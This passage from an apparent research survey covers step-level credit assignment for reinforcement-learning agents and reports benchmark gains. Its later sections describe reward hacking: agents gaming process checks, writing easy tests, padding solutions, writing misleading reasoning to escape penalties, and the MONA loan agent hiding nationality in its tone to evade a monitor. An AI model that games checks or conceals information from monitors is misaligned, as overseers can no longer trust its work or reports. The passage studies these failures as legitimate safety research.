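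*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao et al., 2026) trains agents on questions that come with a list of factual claims the agent must establish. A judge model finds the step at which the retrieved text first supports each claim, and that step earns a share of the credit. The method then compares steps taken by agents that had already established the same claims. If there are too few such steps, it compares steps taken by agents that had established the same number of claims, and failing that, all steps on the question. Matches are easier to find this way than in GiGPO, which compares whole states. The method multiplies the result of the comparison by 0.5 and adds it to the outcome advantage.

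They compared their method with several others on BrowseComp, its Chinese version, GAIA and two versions of Xbench-DeepSearch. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Method | Step credit? | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| C-GRPO, the citation rubric from *Chaining the Evidence* | no | 28.6 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | yes | 24.8 | 31.2 |
| *STAMP* | yes | 28.2 | 32.7 |
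| EG-GRPO | yes | 32.3 | 34.3 |

EG-GRPO gained 5.0 points over GRPO with the 4B model and 3.6 with the 30B model. But step credit was not always better than a richer reward for the whole rollout. C-GRPO beat GiGPO at both sizes and did about as well as *STAMP*.

The reported gain is probably somewhat too high, because the weight of 0.5 was the best of those tested on the same benchmarks. The agent averaged 30.7 with a weight of 0.25 and 29.7 with a weight of 1, both above the outcome-only agent's 27.3. Luo and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis on finding evidence can make the final answer worse. Humans checked the judge on only ten rollouts, where it was right about whether a claim had support 91.0% of the time. Luo and colleagues do not mention repeating the training either.

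### Larger models and other tasks

It is unclear whether the gain shrinks as models get larger. With EG-GRPO, it was smaller at 30B than at 4B, but with Liu, Chen and colleagues' correction, it was slightly larger at 30B (6.3 points) than at 3B (5.7 points). These models are all far from the frontier. The 30B agent trained with EG-GRPO answered 11.1% of BrowseComp questions, while Luo and colleagues list 74.9% for Kimi-K2.5, a much stronger model. An agent that already succeeds on most of its training questions might gain less from step rewards, because it has more successes to learn from.

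Software repair is a natural test of step rewards because the rollouts are long and a program can measure partial progress. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent credit for finding the files it needs and for making failing tests pass. Its rollouts averaged 47 turns in one training run. Each change is repeated in a second copy of the project, where the tests run while the agent continues working. This added only about two seconds of waiting on average.

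Repairing all the failing tests earns 0.2, and opening one of two relevant files earns 0.025. Breaking one of 200 working tests loses about 0.02, so an agent cannot gain reward by breaking something and then repairing it. Each step also receives a small share of the credit for later progress, because a correct edit usually depends on having found the right code. Cui and colleagues report substantial improvements in both repairing faults and writing whole projects. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) also aims to give software agents finer credit, by copying the environment and replaying rollouts from the copied state.

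Rerunning everything is less practical in data science. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trains DataPRM, a process reward model for data-analysis agents. Before judging a step, DataPRM normally reruns all the agent's earlier code to reconstruct its files. *AdaPRA* (2026) compares DataPRM with rubric-based supervision on agents that may spend hours training models in one attempt. Rerunning their code was infeasible, so DataPRM inspected the agents' existing files instead.

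The best-replicated result comes from agents that search within images. *HaPRL* (2026) trained a 4B model in two stages with three random seeds. The second stage, which used only outcome rewards, added 0.88 points after a first stage that also used only outcome rewards, but 5.83 points after one that used step rewards. The final scores were 33.3 and 42.2, with standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.6. Step rewards may therefore be most useful early in training, because they teach the agent skills that outcome rewards can then refine. All three seeds used the same order of training questions, so the standard deviations omit variation from question order, which Jayadas and colleagues included.

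Earlier results from GiGPO and iStar on simulated household tasks and online shopping also favour step credit. Step rewards can evidently work outside text search, but how much they help depends on the task and on how well a program can measure progress.

### How far the gains can be compared

Zhang's survey checked how 42 papers on credit assignment, published up to July 2026, reported their experiments. The papers were not a random sample of the field.

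| What the papers report | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a matched method that credits the whole rollout | 40 |
| An experiment that isolates the credit-assignment method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget throughout the comparison | 19 |
| A number for the extra cost of assigning credit | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Almost every paper compares its method with a sensible baseline, but fewer than half fully match the conditions between the two, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. Seven others repeat only the evaluation, as Wu, Kuang and colleagues did. Repeating the evaluation shows how much an agent's answers vary between attempts, but not whether retraining would produce an equally good agent. Zhang removed an earlier list of reported gains from the survey because differences in models, data, budgets and scoring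 made the gains impossible to compare.

The measured gain from a method can differ a lot between teams, as it did for *STAMP*. The original paper reported that *STAMP* improved a 30B agent by 2.0 points on BrowseComp and 5.5 on the Chinese version. When Luo and colleagues tested it, also at 30B, those gains were 0.5 and 1.7, although the gain on Xbench-DeepSearch was larger than in the original paper.

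The choice of outcome reward can matter as much as step credit. Jayadas and colleagues raised average exact match by 3.4 to 3.6 points by changing only the outcome reward, from exact match to one based on F1. Huang and colleagues gained about as much from crediting searches for coverage. In other work with models of 3B parameters and above, a plain F1 reward did worse than exact match, so neither is always the stronger baseline. A gain over a poorly chosen outcome reward may be weak evidence that judging individual steps helps.

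### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would extend Huang and colleagues' design by training the same model on the same questions under four conditions, with the strength of the updates matched: outcome rewards alone, a whole-rollout bonus, credit for each search, and the same credit shuffled. A fifth condition would spend the extra computation on more ordinary rollouts. Zhang notes that no paper has systematically compared spending a fixed budget on more rollouts with spending it on finer credit, although Surio and colleagues found that doubling the rollouts helped much less than their step credit did.

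Each condition would need several runs with different seeds and question orders. If results vary as much as Jayadas and colleagues found, a gain of 3.4 points would be twice its standard error with two to five runs per condition. Detecting the difference between per-search credit and a whole-rollout bonus would take 9 to 28 runs per condition, because that difference was only 1.4 points of exact match.

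One of Huang and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours on two GPUs, so five runs of each of the five conditions would take roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, plus the time for the extra rollouts. Those runs would settle whether step credit helps a 4B model with short searches. The same comparison on long web searches and software repair would show whether the benefit grows with the length of the task, as it should if the argument for step rewards is right.

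## When step rewards are wrong or can be gamed

A step reward can mislead training in three ways. The label can be wrong, as when a program misses evidence that is plainly in the text. The label can be right about what a step produced while the step's effect on the final result remains unknown. Or the agent can learn to raise its score without doing the task better. These problems need different remedies, and fixing one can make another worse.

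### How often answer matching is wrong

Many rewards for search agents depend on simply checking whether the retrieved text contains the gold answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues audited this check on their training data, 169,615 questions from NQ and HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question comes with annotated supporting documents, so the check should find the gold answer there. It failed for 3,269 of the 90,447 HotpotQA questions (3.61%). Nearly all of these are yes/no questions, whose answers a reader has to infer from the facts. Among the 84,966 HotpotQA questions that aren't yes/no, the check missed only 34 (0.04%), all because of formatting.

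The audit shows that the check rarely misses genuine evidence for ordinary answers. It doesn't show how often the check accepts a passage that mentions the answer without supporting it. Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen but didn't count the cases. For example, a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi, as somebody else's birthplace would count as a hit for the Curious question. The check also ignores word boundaries, so a gold answer of "12" matches "1912". About 16% of the training questions have an accepted answer of four characters or fewer.

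Judging by the audit's counts, accidental matches can be common. The check failed on 3,235 of HotpotQA's 5,481 yes/no questions, so it found a match for the other 2,246 (41%), although encyclopedia articles seldom state a yes or no answer. Most of these matches are presumably accidents, such as "no" inside "novel" or "north". Few answers are that short, so this is close to the worst case. But when Joren and colleagues counted both false positives and false negatives, looking for the gold answer was only 81% accurate at judging whether the evidence was sufficient.

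The yes/no errors seem to do little harm. When Liu, Chen and colleagues retrained their 3B agent without yes/no questions, exact match on NQ and HotpotQA rose by about 0.7 points after 100 steps, and the other five benchmarks hardly changed. This was a single run, and their 10% cap already limited the effect of a wrong label.

### How often judges are wrong

A judge model can recognise support that doesn't repeat the gold answer, but it makes other mistakes. In the studies covered so far, judges of search steps agreed with people just over 80% to about 92% of the time. These figures mostly come from small samples. They also don't separate good steps marked bad from bad steps marked good, so they give only a rough idea of the errors that matter in training.

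Even a low error rate per step affects many rollouts. If a judge labels 90% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it mislabels at least one step in 41% of five-step rollouts and 88% of twenty-step rollouts.

The harm depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose good steps should get +1 and bad ones −1, and the judge gives the wrong label with probability e. A good step then gets an average of

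(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

If a judge scores good steps +1 and bad steps −1 but flips 10% of its scores at random, a good step earns +0.8 on average. The training signal is weaker but still favors good steps. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a judge always approves of one kind of bad step, the agent can earn reward by taking that step more often, and a mistake that was rare when people checked the judge may become common.

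Finding the exact step where an attempt went wrong is hard even in mathematics. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on solutions in which people had marked each step. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, it reached an F1 of 57.5 out of 100, one point above the previous best. Yet when the same model picked one of 1,024 finished solutions to each problem in the MATH benchmark, 62.6% of its choices were right, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. Success at ranking whole attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model can assign credit to the individual steps.

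### Why a log may not show whether a step helped

Even a perfect label for a step leaves open how much the step changed the result. Zhang defines a step's credit as a comparison between two actions taken from the same situation:

credit of an action = average final reward with it − average final reward with an alternative

Under this definition, a step's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with, so researchers must name one. A search for Britney Spears's birthplace might raise the chance of success by 0.4 compared with answering immediately, but it adds nothing compared with a reworded query that returns the same biography. The credit also depends on which agent continues after the step, how many turns it has left and how a program scores the answer.

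To measure this credit experimentally under Zhang's first proposition, a program has to restore the exact situation before the step, run both actions from it, and apply the same rules to everything that follows. The average difference in reward between the two actions is then an unbiased estimate of the credit.

The second proposition shows what can go wrong when researchers have only the text of past rollouts. Suppose an agent reaches the same point many times, with identical text in front of it. A hidden coin flip determines what it does: on heads it searches, and on tails it answers from memory. Every attempt ends in a right answer. Two quite different worlds could produce this log:

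| Coin | What the agent did | Logged result | The other action in world 1 | The other action in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | searched | right | memory would have failed | memory would have worked |
| Tails | answered from memory | right | searching would have worked | searching would have failed |

In world 1, searching always works and memory works half the time, so searching is worth +0.5 relative to memory. In world 2, these success rates are swapped, so searching is worth −0.5. The worlds differ only in the results of actions the agent did not take, so no analysis of the log can distinguish them, however many rollouts it contains.

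The example depends on the coin influencing the agent's choice. This would not normally happen in an agent's own training rollouts, because the agent picks its words using only the text it has seen and fresh random numbers. So if several rollouts share exactly the same text up to some point, the different actions that follow amount to a randomised experiment.

The problem is more serious when the comparison leaves out something that affects both the action and the result. This can happen when the rollouts come from people or another model that had extra information, or when a program treats similar situations as identical. For instance, GiGPO compares actions taken from the same web page, even if the agents reached it by different routes and had different numbers of turns left.

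Restoring a situation exactly is also difficult. A program can feed the saved text back to the model, resume the model from its saved internal state, or restore the environment from a copy. Zhang warns that these are not equivalent. Feeding the text back can add noise to the estimates, and it doesn't restore a web page that has since changed. The survey recommends running branches that are meant to be identical several times to see how much their results differ. A step's estimated credit may be noise if it is smaller than that difference.

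When a search agent uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia and a search engine that always returns the same results, the saved text describes nearly the whole situation. Methods that rerun search agents are well justified in that setting, but less so on the live web. Of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in detail, 32 propose a way to handle steps that are hard to check, 19 address limited replay, and only 10 address hidden state.

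### Agents that aim for the reward

An agent can start gaming a reward as soon as it treats the reward as its goal. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that build prediction models from tables of data. The reward weights predictive performance at 0.55, checks on the code and working process at 0.30, and the plan at 0.15. A hidden test then scores the finished model on a scale where 0 is a trivial baseline and 1 is a reference solution.

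The researchers gave some agents an extra instruction and compared them with agents that worked on the same tasks without it.

| Extra instruction | Change in reward | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the reward, with the criteria hidden | +0.003 | −0.050 |
| Maximise the reward, with the criteria named | +0.014 | −0.039 |
| Treat the reward as the only goal and don't solve the task | −0.027 | −0.083 |

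Under the first two instructions, the reward rose slightly while the quality of the work fell. The third instruction lowered both. In 30 of 40 model-task combinations, agents given the third instruction gained no reward advantage that the checks missed.

The experiment is a mild test because these agents followed a prompt and were not trained on the reward, whereas reinforcement learning tries many variations and reinforces those that score well. Tsymbalov and colleagues keep the exact checks hidden because an agent that knew them could, for example, pass an inspection check by printing a count of the missing values in a table and then do nothing about those values.

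The process checks correlated only weakly with quality, even without deliberate gaming. Tsymbalov and colleagues recalculated the rewards of 3,360 attempts without the final scoring. Within a task, the rank correlation between reward and quality averaged 0.24 when the reward counted only performance and 0.05 when it counted only the code and process checks. Among the seven main ways of running the agents, the one with the highest average reward (0.647) had the lowest quality (0.527), mainly because 31% of its attempts produced no valid submission.

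### Valuing a chain by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues did train models on step scores, and they blame much of the resulting gaming on the usual practice of adding rewards up. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's credit is its own reward plus all later ones. They replace this sum with the lowest score from that step onwards, and give zero credit to steps after the worst one. The table applies both rules to an invented solution.

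| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Outlines a plan | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Makes a wrong calculation | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Draws a conclusion | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives this failed solution a total of 0.3, and restating the problem once more would raise it to 1.1. Under the worst-step rule, the solution scores −0.9 no matter how much harmless text the model adds.

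A 7B mathematics model trained on the sum of its step rewards learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. With the worst-step rule, the model averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 when trained on final answers alone. On one benchmark, it needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

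The worst-step rule delayed gaming but did not prevent it. At training step 270, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so it gave these replies high scores. The rule may encourage them, because a reply with one harmless step contains no bad step. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

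The rule also suits mathematics better than search. One wrong calculation usually spoils a solution, but an agent can recover from a poor query. In rollout A, the needless third search would probably have the lowest score, so the two useful searches before it would receive the same low credit.

### Penalties on what the agent writes

An agent can also respond to a penalty by changing how it describes its behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Suppose a judge scores an agent's written checks of whether it has enough evidence, and penalises it for writing "I have no source for her birthplace" and then answering anyway. The developer wants the agent to search again, but the agent can avoid the penalty more easily by writing that the evidence is clear. It would still answer from memory, and people reading its reasoning would be less likely to notice.

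It is safer to score the agent's choice to search or answer against the text it had retrieved. The agent's remarks about its evidence can then remain unscored and useful for monitoring. HiPRAG's under-search check and the faithfulness rewards both judge what the agent writes, so both carry this risk.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show that an agent can pass a check on its text while using information the check forbids. Their agent first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten version. They built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

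After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions still depended on nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher, whom the data marked for acceptance, favourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it stressed how little money the same teacher had left each year.

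This behaviour came from the reward for right decisions, which training passed back to the rewriting step, rather than from the penalty. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the agent still hid the information in its tone. Leaving the agent's text unscored therefore removes one reason for concealment but not all of them.

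### Small weights and checkable answers

The simplest precaution is to give step rewards little weight, as Liu, Chen and colleagues do with their cap. This works well against random errors but less well against systematic ones, because a small but consistent error builds up over many groups, just as a small correction does. A small weight also gives no protection in tied groups, where the step rewards alone determine GRPO's update.

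Another precaution is to combine step scores with answers that a program can check. Cheng and colleagues used step scores on all 8,000 of their training problems and supplied the right answer for only 800. This kept training stable and raised the 7B mathematics model's average to 53.3. The gain in accuracy is less convincing than the stability, because nearly all of the 4-point lead over step scores alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four rose by only 0.6.

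Checkable answers don't rule out gaming either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards for another 7B model, training collapsed at step 365, five updates after the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. A filter that withheld the correctness reward from such solutions helped little, because the model learned forms of repetition that the filter did not detect.

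### Checking judges against re-runs

Zhang recommends testing judges against actual continuations. A researcher would restore the situation before a sample of steps, run the original action and an alternative many times, and check whether the judge favours the action that leads to better results. Surio and colleagues tested credit-assignment methods in much this way. Testing a judge like this would show how often it is wrong about a step's effect, which measuring its agreement with human opinion cannot. The test would take a lot of computation, and researchers would have to repeat it as the agent changed.

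Re-runs measure how much a step contributes to the final reward, including any reward gained by exploiting a flaw. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan agent. They scored each rewritten application by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the copy to the decisions that earned the most reward.

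Calibrating a judge in this way is therefore safest when the final reward is hard to exploit. A reward for matching a short gold answer is fairly safe, although the agent can still earn it by answering from memory. A judge's overall grade for a research report is riskier, since a step could earn credit by making the report look better than it is.

### Approving each step without passing later rewards back

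Farquhar and colleagues propose a method, MONA, that removes the incentive to set up a later reward. It changes what each step is trying to maximise:

ordinary training: the step's own reward + all later rewards

MONA: the step's own reward + an overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or a model, estimates how useful the step will be without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as helpful. Under this method, the search for Spears's birthplace in rollout B would get full credit despite the later misreading.

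In the loan task, an agent trained with MONA made about as many right decisions as possible without using nationality. Changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance. MONA and the training method it was compared with used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In a second experiment, an agent had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the agent to write very easy tests, so bad programs earned high rewards. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate tests. This pattern held across ten training runs per method. A research agent could game its reward in the same way if it chose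 which claims its report had to support and listed only those that were easy to support.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A search agent might similarly lose credit for an odd query that leads to the right page two steps later.

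MONA also makes errors in the step labels more harmful. Under ordinary training, a useful search that the judge underrates can still earn credit when the agent answers correctly. MONA doesn't pass that credit back to the search, so the judge's error goes uncorrected.

MONA also does not prevent gaming within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, and a search agent could phrase a query to impress the judge. The experiments with language models had only two steps, so they don't show how well MONA works over dozens of searches. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time unless even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable. In other cases, they recommended closer monitoring for reward hacking.
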